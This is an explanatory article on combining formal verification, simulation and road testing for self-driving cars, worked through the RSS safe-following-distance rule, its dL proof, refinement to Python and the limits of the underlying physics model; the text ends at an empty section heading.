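# Combining formal proof with simulation and testing in safety-critical autonomous systems

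## What do proof, simulation and testing each examine?

An autonomous system is a machine that receives a goal from people and decides for itself how to reach it. Self-driving cars are a familiar example; others work in the air, under the sea and in space. Such a system is safety-critical if a wrong decision can injure or kill someone. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, distinguishes these machines from factory robots. A robot on an assembly line may run without human help, but its owners strictly control its surroundings. An autonomous system meets situations that its designers did not foresee, and nobody can test them all beforehand.

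Testing runs the machine itself and records what happens. Simulation runs a computer model of the machine and its surroundings. Formal verification proves mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that every behaviour of a model or program meets a stated property. Proof is the least used of the three in practice. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 30% of the developers who answered had checked their models by testing, 24% by simulation and 10% by automated analysis of the model, the category closest to proof. For the autonomous functions themselves, the figure for automated analysis was 3%. The samples were small (37 and 34 people), so the order matters more than the exact percentages.

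### One car behind another

One example is an automated car that must not hit the car ahead of it in its lane. In everyday talk about whether "the car is safe", people conflate five things that need separate names.

The *requirement* is the condition that must hold, in this case that the rear car never reaches the front car. In symbols, it is x₁ ≤ x₂ at every moment, where x₁ and x₂ are the positions of the rear and front cars along the lane. The *controller* is the software that reads speed and distance and sets how hard the car brakes or accelerates. The *plant* is the physical system it controls, which here is the car with its brakes, tyres and motion. The *model* is a mathematical description of the controller and plant together. The simplest model leaves out tyres and hills, so a car's position changes at the rate of its speed, and its speed changes at the rate of the chosen acceleration.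 Such a model is a *hybrid system* because it combines abrupt software decisions with continuous physical motion. The *implementation* is the code that runs in the vehicle.

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) worked through this case from the mathematics to running code. They studied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules on which the company Mobileye bases its self-driving car. RSS defines a safe distance between a car and the one ahead, which depends on the speeds of both. The rear car may move in any way its physical limits allow until the gap falls below that distance, when it must brake within a fixed reaction time.

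### What is real in each method

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compares the methods element by element, and the comparison applies equally well to the following car.

A test or simulation runs one version of the control algorithm with particular settings, such as a top speed of 2 metres per second. A proof can leave the top speed as a symbol V and cover every speed from zero to V, for any value of V. It can also leave the controller's choices open within limits, and so cover a whole family of algorithms.

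Testing has the advantage in examining physics, because only a test uses a real robot in a real place. Simulation and proof both rely on a model to work out what a braking command does. NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines a simulation as the manipulation of a model, and this applies even when a simulator's graphics look like a street.

A test can use a loosely worded requirement, such as "The robot should not collide with obstacles", which lets people argue afterwards that a light bump was better than the alternative. A proof needs a formula that unambiguously separates right from wrong behaviour. Testing produces a record of the runs and their outcomes, while a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks formal proofs, produces a certificate covering all executions of the model, even if there are infinitely many.

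A road test of a car following another runs real code on real brakes, perhaps on a wet road, for an afternoon. A simulation may run the same code, but it feeds the code calculated sensor readings and uses equations to work out the effect of its braking commands. A proof may not examine the code at all. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, describe this as a trade-off between coverage and realism, with simulation in the middle. They add that engineers usually prove one property at a time, whereas a simulation can check many traffic rules in the same run. Two properties proved of the same model under the same assumptions must hold together, but properties proved under different assumptions may not if those assumptions conflict at some junction.

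### "For all runs" and "for these runs"

Call one complete history of the two cars a run: the starting speeds and gap, and everything both cars do afterwards. A safety requirement is a claim about the whole set R of possible runs:

for every run r in R, there is no collision in r.

A single run with a collision refutes this claim, but collision-free runs cannot establish it unless they cover every member of R. NASA describes testing as yielding data "at discrete points", and the claim also covers everything between those points.

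Even when R is finite, it can be too large to test every member. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Checking all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. A modern chip doing a billion a second would need about seven months, but no chip could test every speed and gap on a road, because these vary continuously. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none, and that stronger assurance requires reasoning from the mechanism's structure rather than treating it as a black box.

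A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. For example, a car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. A tester could confirm that distance, then try 25 and 30 metres per second, but the algebra covers every speed, provided that the car brakes steadily at b.

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small neural networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open driving simulator. For many points along a road, they took a clear image and the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two in proportions from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full condition). They then calculated bounds on the steering error for every blend in that range. On an urban road, a network trained only in clear weather looked acceptable in the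 full conditions, with an error averaged along the road of 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun. But the error was highest at intermediate blends, reaching 1.01 of the tolerance at 0.41 for fog and 1.87 at 0.60 for low sun.

Checking only the full-strength images would have passed this network twice, but simulated driving would have failed it, because it left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The example is therefore stronger evidence against spot checks of single images than against driving tests, and Ghalan and colleagues call their evidence of failures between test cases preliminary. Their "for all" claim covers only blends of those image pairs. They left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

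Successful tests support a weaker, statistical kind of claim, but this can require a great deal of driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, for a road with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing an improvement at the 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion kilometres. Manufacturers often quote simulated miles instead, but Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that this figure has no technical value until someone explains how simulated miles correspond to real ones. Testers of ordinary software can measure whether they have exercised every line or branch, but Sifakis finds no comparable measure for driving. Concentrating on the hardest scenarios does not solve the problem, because simulated trials have shown that an AI driver that copes with a difficult junction may still fail at an easy one.

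Ghalan and colleagues proved limits on what a neural network can output, though only for steering and for networks of at most about 100,000 artificial neurons. It is therefore too strong, as a general rule, to hold as Sifakis does that testing is the only way to check the behaviour of neural networks, so that claims about it can be refuted but never proved.

### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

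According to NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, *verification* shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, while *validation* shows that it achieves its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA's verification is broader than formal verification, since a test or an inspection can also show compliance. Formal verification is the strict form, in which the requirement is a formula and the evidence is a proof.

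For the car following another, verification checks whether the controller keeps x₁ ≤ x₂ in the model. Validation checks whether that formula expresses what people want from a car and whether the model's equations describe a car on a wet road well enough, neither of which a proof about the model can settle.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used a toy program to show how a specification can fail to capture what its author intended. The specification is: given a number C, produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and gives it 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof was sound, but the author had forgotten to rule out 1. Even with 1 ruled out, the program can still return −1 and −14. Robot safety requirements can have the same problem. Passive safety, a common one, requires only that the robot be stationary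 whenever a collision happens. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot can satisfy this requirement by stopping in front of something that has no room left to avoid the robot. They also proved a stricter property, under which the robot leaves others enough room to brake.

The model can be wrong as well. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith argued that proving the system correct would not have helped, because the moon was not in the designers' model. What computer scientists call a proof of correctness, he argued, shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, are consistent with each other. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, made the same criticism and traced virtually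 all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. Leahy and colleagues attribute the difficulty for autonomous systems to "unknown unknowns", features of the environment that designers cannot model because they do not know about them.

### A proposed division of labour

Each method misses some problems, so Strauss and Mitsch propose using each for what it does best. Proof guarantees correctness in a model of physics. Refinement and a compiler with its own correctness proof then carry that guarantee towards the code. Refinement is a relation between a concrete program and an abstract model in which the model allows everything the program does. Simulation and testing examine the model's *fidelity*, meaning how closely it matches the real system in the respects that matter, and how the code behaves under particular settings. Those settings can make a large difference to behaviour within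 what the proof allows. Strauss and Mitsch simulated two cars driving towards each other with reaction times of 1 and 6. The proof covers both, but the cars stopped much closer together with the shorter time.

The proposal's bold claim is that proof and refinement, once complete, "eliminate the need for correctness testing". This holds inside the model, but the model is simpler than a car. It omits tyre friction, which would make the equations much harder to reason about. The compiler proof also treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. Strauss and Mitsch acknowledge this gap, which other techniques can close. Dijkstra had answered the objection about arithmetic long before. He said that anyone who proves a program correct for a perfect machine should not be amazed when it fails on an imperfect one, and that the remedy is to state which properties of the machine the proof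 needs.

A simulation is itself built on a model, so Smith argues that it tests the program against that model, never the model against the world. Strauss and Mitsch's simulated cars, for example, obey the same motion equations as their proof, so even perfect agreement between the two would not reveal any errors caused by leaving out friction. A simulator with more detailed physics can show that the simple model fails once tyres slip, but it is still a model itself. Schwammberger and colleagues therefore require engineers to check the simulator against data from physical tests. Smith is right about simulators that have not been checked this way, but a checked simulator can give some evidence of how closely the proof's model matches the world.

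The results of proof, simulation and testing are therefore best read as conditional, each depending on its own premises. The table also includes monitors, which check recorded or live data for behaviour that the model does not allow.

| Layer | What it takes as given | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | The requirement, the equations of motion, the limits on braking and reaction time | No run of the model violates the requirement |
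| Refinement and verified compilation | The proof about the model; idealisations such as exact arithmetic | The code does only what the model's controller allows |
| Simulation | The simulator's physics and sensors; the choice of scenarios | Failures in the simulated runs; the effect of particular settings; disagreement between models |
| Monitoring | The model; accurate measurements | Whether the observed behaviour fits the model |
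| Road test | That the roads, weather and traffic chosen resemble those of later use | How the real car behaved on those drives, including any failures |

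## What does a safety proof about a moving car establish?

A theorem prover works on formulas, so someone must first describe the car, its software and its motion in a language with an exact meaning. Strauss and Mitsch use *differential dynamic logic* (dL), a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems, and KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that implements it. Platzer (2019) reports in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that the same prover has been used for ground robots, railways and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X.

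### A program that includes motion

dL represents a hybrid system as a *hybrid program*, which looks like an ordinary computer program except that one of its instructions is a differential equation.

| Instruction | Effect | Example with cars |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | Sets x at once to the value of e | Restart a clock |
| `x := *` | Sets x to any real number | The driver ahead picks some acceleration |
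| `?P` | Continues if P is true, otherwise discards the run | Keep only accelerations the engine can deliver |
| `α; β` | Runs α, then β | Decide, then move |
| `α ∪ β` | Runs either α or β | Accelerate or brake |
| `α*` | Repeats α any number of times, including none | Decide and move, over and over |
| `{x′ = f & Q}` | Changes x at the rate f for any length of time, as long as Q stays true | Position changes at the rate of speed, while the car does not roll backwards |

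The instructions `x := *` and `α ∪ β` leave a choice open. Platzer wants this because nobody knows exactly what the car in front will do, and because engineers who know what their own controller will do may still prefer a less specific model, which is easier to reason about.

A safety claim in dL has the form

A → [α] P

which means: if A is true at the start, then P is true after every run of the program α. The motion in α may stop after any length of time, so a condition that holds after every run also holds at every moment along the way. A companion form, ⟨α⟩ P, means that at least one run of α ends with P true.

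Most of the difficulty in getting such a formula right lies in A. Platzer shows this with a bouncing ball that starts at height H. It seems obvious that the ball will never rise above H, but the formula is false as first written, since someone may have thrown the ball upwards. It becomes provable once A also requires that the ball start at rest, that gravity pull downwards and that the bounce return the ball at the speed at which it landed. (The last condition is stricter than necessary, but it keeps the formulas short.)

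Assumptions can also appear inside α, where they are easier to overlook. A run that fails a test in α is discarded, so it cannot be a counterexample. If α contains a test that the lead car brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared (m/s²), the proof covers only lead cars that stay within that limit, even if A does not mention it.

### The following rule as a formula

The RSS rule that Strauss and Mitsch wrote in this language comes from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who were then at Mobileye. They offered RSS as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the tort law principle that people should take reasonable care when they might harm others. They aimed for a car that never causes an accident. They did not try to guarantee that it is never in one, because a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one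 of them swerves into it, and it could avoid all such positions only by staying in the parking lot.

An RSS rule pairs a condition with a response. If the condition holds, the response will keep the car safe from then on. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind these rules, requires the condition to use only present quantities, such as speeds and distances, so that the car can check it immediately. For one car following another, the condition is a minimum gap and the response is to brake.

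Let x₁ be the position of the rear car's front bumper and x₂ that of the lead car's rear bumper, v₁ and v₂ the two speeds, and u₁ and u₂ the accelerations that the two cars choose. Four constants describe what the cars can do: the reaction time ρ, the maximum acceleration a, the braking b that the rear car can guarantee, and the hardest braking B of which the lead car is capable. If D is the safe distance, the formula has this shape:

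```
A → [ ( ( ?(x₂ − x₁ ≥ D); free  ∪  ?(x₂ − x₁ ≤ D); respond );
        t := 0; move )* ]  x₁ ≤ x₂
```

Under *free*, both cars may choose any acceleration from −B to a. Under *respond*, the rear car must brake at b or harder, while the lead car may do anything except brake harder than B. Under *move*, both cars follow the simple equations of motion for at most ρ seconds, and neither goes backwards. The starting condition A requires the gap to be at least D, the constants to be positive, and b to be smaller than B.

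Together, *free* and *respond* define a *control envelope*, the set of all control choices that a proof permits in a given state. Both a controller that brakes early and one that accelerates until the last permitted moment stay inside the envelope.

In *respond*, a car that has stopped may also set its acceleration to zero. The model needs this option because a stopped car that kept braking would reach a negative speed, which *move* forbids. No more time could then pass in the model, so the theorem would cover nothing after the first standstill.

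### Where the safe distance comes from

Suppose that the gap is just large enough for free driving, and that everything then goes as badly as the limits allow. The lead car brakes at B until it stops, which takes it v₂²/(2B) metres. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole reaction time and covers v₁ρ + ½aρ² metres. It is now travelling at v₁ + ρa. It brakes at b, and needs another (v₁ + ρa)²/(2b) metres to stop. The gap must make up the difference between the two distances, and it cannot be less than zero:

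D = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B))

If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rear car travels 21 metres while it reacts and reaches 22 m/s. It then needs 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The lead car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. A two-second rule, of the kind some driver-assistance systems use, would give 40 metres.

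The formula in Strauss and Mitsch's article contains an error, so anyone using it should compare it with the original. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have ½aρ² in the second term, but Strauss and Mitsch print ½a, which is an acceleration and cannot be added to a distance. The error doesn't change the result in the example above, because ρ is 1. With a reaction time of 2 seconds, the correct gap is 91 metres and the printed formula gives 88, from which the rear car could hit the stopped lead car at about 5 m/s. The article also gives the starting gap as x₁ − x₂ instead of x₂ − x₁, and omits a minus sign from the lead car's limit in the braking response, so that read literally the car would have to accelerate. A sound prover could not have accepted these formulas as printed, so the errors are probably in the typesetting and not in the file that KeYmaera X checked. But the proof applies to that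 file, so a programmer who works from the article is relying on its proofreading.

### Why the gap is enough

The program repeats its cycle of deciding and moving without limit, so nobody can check the cycles one at a time. The proof instead uses a *loop invariant*, a condition J with three properties: J is true at the start, J implies that there is no collision, and if J is true before one cycle then it is true after it. By induction J is then true for ever. The invariant here is

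x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

(The article has v₁ in the last term too, which is another slip.) The left side of the second inequality is where the rear car would stop if it braked at b from now on, and the right side is where the lead car would stop if it braked at B. So the invariant is that the rear car is behind the lead car and its stopping point is not beyond the lead car's.

Braking preserves the second inequality because the two cars' stopping points never move closer together. If the rear car decelerates at d, its stopping point moves at the rate v₁(1 − d/b). Since d is at least b, that rate is zero or negative, so the stopping point never moves forward. The lead car's stopping point moves at the rate v₂(1 + u₂/B), which is never negative as long as the car brakes no harder than B.

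In free driving the rear car's stopping point moves forward, and the formula for D calculates the most it can move. If the gap was at least D when the rear car made its decision, up to ρ seconds later its stopping point has not passed the lead car's, and the rear car can check the gap again.

The cars cannot overlap partway through and still come to rest in the right order. Suppose the bumpers meet while the cars are moving. The positions are then equal, so the invariant requires v₁²/b ≤ v₂²/B. Because b is smaller than B, the rear car must be slower than the lead car, so it cannot have been closing the gap. The cars can touch only when both are stationary, and the requirement x₁ ≤ x₂ allows this gap of exactly zero.

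After KeYmaera X has processed the program and solved the equations of motion, it must still prove inequalities between polynomials and fractions. A procedure can in principle decide every such inequality, but it did not finish in a reasonable time on these, so Strauss and Mitsch had to supply intermediate lemmas that matched each part of the invariant with the corresponding part of D.

They also proved that D is the smallest safe distance. The theorem is of the ⟨α⟩ kind: for any positive ε, some run that starts with a gap of D − ε ends in a collision. In that run, the rear car accelerates for ρ seconds while the lead car brakes at B, which is the bad case the formula came from. (The article's proof sketch has the lead car braking at the gentler rate b, but then no collision would follow.) The proof goes through the braking cycle twice because one car usually stops first and must then set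 its acceleration to zero while the other keeps moving. In the example, the lead car stops after 2.5 seconds and the rear car after 6.5.

"Smallest" here means the smallest distance that is safe under the worst permitted behaviour, which can be far longer than an ordinary incident requires. *ScenePilot* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous test scenarios for automated cars, calls the RSS distance conservative because the formula assumes that the rear car may still be accelerating during the reaction time and that its brakes are weak. If the rear car in the example held its speed for the one-second reaction time and then braked at 8 m/s² like the lead car, 20 metres would be enough. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which shows that nobody can shorten the distance without ruling out some of the behaviour that the model permits.

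Strauss and Mitsch proved the corresponding pair of theorems for two cars that meet head-on in one lane. Both cars must brake, and with the same numbers the safe distance is 163 metres. They left movement across lanes for later work.

### The same gap on a wet road

Now suppose the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 4 because it is on wet tarmac. The lead car is on a better patch of road and still brakes at 8. The safe distance is now 76.7 metres, but the formula in the rear car's software still uses 4, so the car has kept only 56.5 metres.

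The lead car stops after 25 metres, so the rear car has 81.5 metres before it reaches the lead car's bumper. It travels 21 metres while it reacts. Over the remaining 60.5 metres, braking at 3 m/s² slows it from 22 m/s to √(22² − 2 × 3 × 60.5) = 11 m/s, so it hits the stationary lead car at about 40 km/h.

The theorem is still true. It covers only cars that brake at b or harder when they have to respond, and with b set to 4, the wet car did not brake that hard. Its drive failed the test in *respond*, so the proof did not cover it. The proof established an implication, and the wet road made the "if" part false. Detecting this requires a monitor or some other check on the running car, because nothing in the proof reveals it.

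### What the equations leave out

The most thorough criticism of this kind came from Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019). Their paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, reports on a project that Intel funded to examine and improve RSS, the rule that Intel and Mobileye were using in their test cars. They went back to Newtonian mechanics to examine what the two braking constants depend on.

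A car cannot brake harder than its tyres grip. That grip depends on the tyres as well as the road, so no one can set a firm upper limit on B without also deciding what tyres other people may fit. On a descent of one in ten, gravity reduces braking by about 1 m/s², enough to turn the example's 4 m/s² into 3. In a bend, the tyres must also supply the force that turns the car. If they can supply 5 m/s² in all and the bend takes 4, then 3 remain for braking, because the two forces are at right angles. RSS measures position along the lane, so its model treats a curved road as a straight line and leaves out this loss of grip.

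The model's controller receives the exact gap and both exact speeds, while a real one relies on sensors, and there is always some small probability that a series of bad readings will cause it to make a wrong decision. It may not have accurate information about the state of its own brakes, which can be hot, worn or wet. It has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes.

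Other road users may also behave in ways the rule does not account for. Koopman and colleagues mention a lead car that slides backwards down an icy hill, one that stops abruptly when it hits a fallen boulder, one that cuts in too close, and one that swerves aside to reveal a much slower car just ahead.

The model also makes a less visible simplification: both cars choose their accelerations at the same instants, whereas a real driver can brake or accelerate at any time. Mitsch and colleagues removed the same simplification from their work on robots by putting the obstacle's decisions in an inner loop, so that the obstacle can change course any number of times before the robot reacts. For the two cars the simplification is probably harmless, because the lead car's stopping point cannot move backwards however often its driver changes pedals, but the theorem as stated does not cover drives in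 which the cars choose at different times.

Koopman and colleagues found a gap in the formula. Suppose that the rear car has the better brakes, as can easily happen when a car follows an old lorry. If it brakes at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 4, with the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 1.25 metres. But in the first second, while the rear car accelerates and the lead vehicle brakes, the gap shrinks by 3 metres. The formula misses the collision because it compares only the stopping positions, which can be in the right order even if the rear car would have to pass through the lead vehicle to reach its own. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for the moment when the two speeds are equal, which gives 7.5 metres. This does not refute either earlier proof, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b is smaller than B, and Strauss and Mitsch include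 this as an explicit condition in A. But the formula can give an unsafe distance if it is used without that condition.

### Allowing for the worst

An engineer can choose the constants pessimistically. The theorem holds for all values of ρ, a, b and B that satisfy A, so the engineer can put in 3 where the brakes usually give 4 without needing a new proof. The car must then keep a longer distance. Each row below changes one thing in the example and keeps the rest the same.

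| What the rear car allows for | Gap it must keep |
|---|---|
| The original values | 56.5 m |
| A gap up to 2 m shorter than measured | 58.5 m |
| A lead car that can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Its own speed up to 1 m/s above the measured value | 63.1 m |
| Its own braking as low as 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| A lead car that can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| A reaction time of 2 s | 91.0 m |

A car that allowed for everything in the table at once would need a gap of 152 metres, more than seven seconds of driving at that speed. Koopman and colleagues calculated a gap of 40.5 metres for two cars travelling at 25 m/s on a good surface, and 695 metres if only the rear car is on ice. No one will keep a 695-metre gap on a dry summer motorway, and other drivers would fill it if anyone tried.

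Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognised this trade-off. If B is too low, the model will sometimes be wrong about the car ahead. If it is infinite, the car must treat everything in front of it as stationary, and traffic cannot flow. They proposed that regulators set reasonable values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. This would clarify what each driver may expect of the others and help courts decide who was at fault, but it would not improve the tyres' grip.

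To keep the proof and still allow driving at sensible distances, Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the conditions in which a car may operate into many small regions, such as flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, or steep road with ice. Inside each region the constants have firm limits and the proof applies. The only uncertainty left is whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in, and the software can judge this using probabilities and prior knowledge, such as the fact that bridges freeze before the rest of the road. The researchers rejected the alternative of feeding probability distributions through the formula, because it would defeat much of the purpose of a proof.

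Koopman and colleagues concede that this can look like moving the uncertainty around. The uncertainty is still better placed there, because "This road will let me brake at 0.6 g" is a definite claim, and engineers can test each region's worst case on a track. But the car must be right about road it has not yet reached. In the example, it needs 81.5 metres to react and stop, and one patch of ice on that stretch is enough to make the premise false. They left the mathematics of moving between regions to future work.

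### Proving things about richer equations

The other response is to put more of the physics into the model, which makes the proof harder. With constant acceleration, a car's position is a simple polynomial in time, and KeYmaera X can find this solution and use it in the proof. Strauss and Mitsch point out that when tyre friction is added, there is no longer a formula for the solution.

A proof can sometimes work without a solution to the equations of motion. The argument above about stopping points used only the direction in which they were moving, not where the cars would be after t seconds. dL has rules for this kind of reasoning. If a quantity starts at zero or above, and the equations of motion never let it decrease, it stays at zero or above. The hard part is finding a quantity that works.

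Mitsch and colleagues built bounded errors into their model of a robot. In one version, an unknown factor, never below some Δ, multiplies the chosen acceleration. The factor can change at each decision but stays constant in between, so the ground may be perfect while the robot accelerates and slippery as soon as it brakes. The safety condition then has bΔ wherever it had b. With Δ = 0.75, our rear car's braking of 4 m/s² becomes 3 m/s². They also proved versions that allow for errors in measured position and speed.

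Real disturbances also change between decisions. *A Real-Analytic Approach to Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Logic* (Hellwig and Platzer, 2025) extends dL so that a model can include a disturbance that varies during the motion, even if only its bounds are known. For a car, one might write v′ = −b + w, where w represents slope and wind and lies between two bounds. All changes during the motion must be smooth in a strong mathematical sense, which matters on roads because w cannot jump. The edge of a sheet of ice would have to be modelled as a separate, discrete event. The paper's own demonstration concerns a pendulum and does not prove anything about tyres.

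*Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (Panja and Platzer, 2026) gives rules for checking, before anyone designs a controller, whether it will always have a safe choice available. The rules reduce this question to an inequality. In one example, a follower must stay at least a distance d behind a lead car moving at constant speed v. Let h be the gap minus d, and let λ be any positive number. If the follower's speed never exceeds v + λh, the gap never falls below d. The follower may close in quickly from far away, but as h shrinks to zero it must slow to the lead car's speed. Standing still always satisfies the inequality, so a safe choice always exists. The same rules can check *control barrier functions*, formulas that engineers widely use to generate safe controllers, often without verifying the formulas first.

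However, the example is much simpler than RSS. The follower sets its speed directly, as if it could drop from 20 m/s to zero instantly, and the lead car never brakes. Panja and Platzer derived their rules from those of dL but have not yet implemented them in KeYmaera X. Both papers extend what one can prove in principle, but neither has yet produced a following distance for a car with realistic tyres.

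*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) gives a sense of what is feasible with driving software now in use. It studies the component of Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving, that steers the car along a planned path. The usual model of a steered car, the bicycle model, contains sines, cosines and a tangent, and Ishii found its properties difficult to prove in KeYmaera X. Ishii instead modelled the path as seen from the driver's seat, where the next point moves towards the car along an arc, and the equations for that motion need only multiplication and subtraction. The new model also replaces Autoware's detailed control law with a free choice of curvature and acceleration, within limits. Ishii proved that in this simpler model the car keeps close to its planned position and speed and can reach the next point.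 The proof did not establish that Autoware's own behaviour always falls within the simpler model, so Ishii looked for evidence of this in recorded simulator runs.

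## How does a proof about a model carry over to running code?

The safety proof for a car that follows another covers a range of controllers, but the car runs one program, written in a particular language for a particular kind of chip. Engineers take several steps to get from the model to that program, and any of them could introduce behaviour that the proof does not cover.

### Safety passes down, collisions pass up

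Let β be an abstract program, such as a control envelope, and α a more concrete one. In *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, Prebet and Platzer (2024) say that α refines β, written α ≤ β, if β can reach every state that α can reach from the same starting state. Suppose that β may set the rear car's acceleration to anything from −8 to 2 m/s², while α always sets it to 1 m/s². Then α refines β, because β can do whatever α does by choosing 1.

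Their logic, *differential refinement logic* (dRL), extends dL by treating α ≤ β as a formula like any other. An engineer can therefore state that a refinement holds only under some condition, such as a > 0.

Safety passes from the abstract program to the concrete one. If P is true in every state that β can reach, and α can reach only some of those states, then P is true in every state that α can reach:

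α ≤ β → ([β] P → [α] P)

Counterexamples carry over in the opposite direction, from the code to the model. If some run of α ends in a collision, β can reach the same collision, so the abstract model is unsafe too. This helps in debugging a model that nobody has proved safe yet. If the model has a safety proof, a collision under the conditions the proof assumes means that the code does not refine the model.

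Refinement can also make the original proof easier. Prebet and Platzer give the example of a car that must stop before a wall. In a simple model, the controller always runs before the car leaves a safe region. This model is easy to reason about but unrealistic, because a clock determines when real controllers run. An engineer can prove the simple model safe, then prove that the clock-driven model refines it.

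### Progress needs its own proof

The program `?false`, a test that always fails, has no completed runs and reaches no states, so it refines every program and satisfies every safety property. A more realistic example is a car that never leaves its parking space. The RSS envelope permits this, and the car will never hit anything in front of it.

The rule for progress therefore runs in the opposite direction to the rule for safety. As *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) sets out, a refinement α ≤ β gives

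⟨α⟩ P → ⟨β⟩ P

so if the concrete program can reach a goal, the abstract one can as well. The converse fails because the run that reaches the goal may be one that the concrete program leaves out. Strauss and Mitsch's optimality theorem, for example, is a ⟨ ⟩ statement about collisions, and a cautious controller that refines the model may never have one.

A program can also lose behaviour by accident. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, consider a programmer who adds `?x = 0; x := 1` to a system that does not otherwise use x. If x starts at 0, the addition is harmless when it runs once, but inside a loop the test fails on the second pass and the program cannot continue. The program would still satisfy its safety property, but only because it had stopped doing anything.

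### From the following rule to Python

Strauss and Mitsch implemented their proved model of the following rule in Python, but first had to settle four things the model leaves unspecified.

When the gap is exactly the safe distance, the model allows both free driving and braking, so the programmer must pick one. The programmer must also choose specific values for the acceleration, and a simple controller might use only full acceleration, minimum braking and maximum braking. The time between decisions needs a value too. The reaction time ρ is the cautious choice, but the step must end early if a car stops, since the model does not allow negative speeds. For example, a car travelling at 2 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² stops after half a second, even if ρ is 1 second. The model also repeats its cycle any number of times, whereas a simulation needs a fixed length.

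Strauss and Mitsch express the result in det-HP, a small, deterministic subset of hybrid programs. Each of its four constructions has a direct counterpart in Python.

| Construction | As a hybrid program | In Python |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | `x := e` | `x = e` |
| Sequence | `α; β` | α, then β |
| Condition | `(?P; α) ∪ (?¬P; β)` | `if P: α else: β` |
| Loop | `(?P; α)*; ?¬P` | `while P: α` |

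In the condition, the choice is deterministic because both branches begin with a test and exactly one of the tests succeeds in any state.

det-HP has no differential equations. To simulate the cars, a programmer must replace the equations of motion with formulas for position and speed after a chosen time. With constant acceleration these formulas are exact, but with tyre friction the programmer would have to approximate.

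The refinement proof that Strauss and Mitsch give is for one simple controller for free driving:

```
u1 := a;  u2 := −B
```

The rear car accelerates as hard as it can while the lead car brakes as hard as it can. The model instead assigns each acceleration an arbitrary value and then tests that it lies between −B and a. Setting the rear car's acceleration, u₁, to a refines setting it to an arbitrary value, because a is one of the values available. The test then succeeds because a and B are assumed to be positive, so −B ≤ a. The same argument works for the lead car, whose acceleration of −B is also within the range.

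This replaces only one part of the larger program, but Prebet and Platzer's 2026 paper gives rules for such replacements. If one program refines another in every state, it can replace the other inside a sequence, choice or loop, and the resulting program will refine the original. If the refinement depends on a condition, the proof must also show that the condition holds where the replacement is made. This is easy here because the program never changes a or B.

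Strauss and Mitsch published their proof in 2023, and Prebet and Platzer reported in 2024 that nobody had yet implemented dRL. Strauss and Mitsch therefore did the refinement proof by hand, though KeYmaera X checked the safety proof. Prebet and Platzer have now added dRL to the prover's core, which took them about four hours and 300 lines of code.

The last step is compilation. Strauss and Mitsch prove, again by hand, that if the Python program starts in state ν and finishes in state ω, then the det-HP program can also go from ν to ω. They prove this for each construct in turn. For a conditional, they show that the condition P has the same truth value in Python and dL, so Python runs the branch whose test succeeds in the hybrid program. Combined with the refinement, this means that any collision in the compiled simulation is also a collision in the original model.

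The theorem covers only programs that finish. A controller that loops forever has no final state, so the theorem holds for it trivially. A programmer can avoid this problem by fixing the run at any chosen length.

The code also sets u₂, the acceleration of the other car, so it is a simulator of both cars rather than a controller for one. On a road, the software would set only u₁, and the driver ahead would determine u₂.

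### When rounding changes the answer

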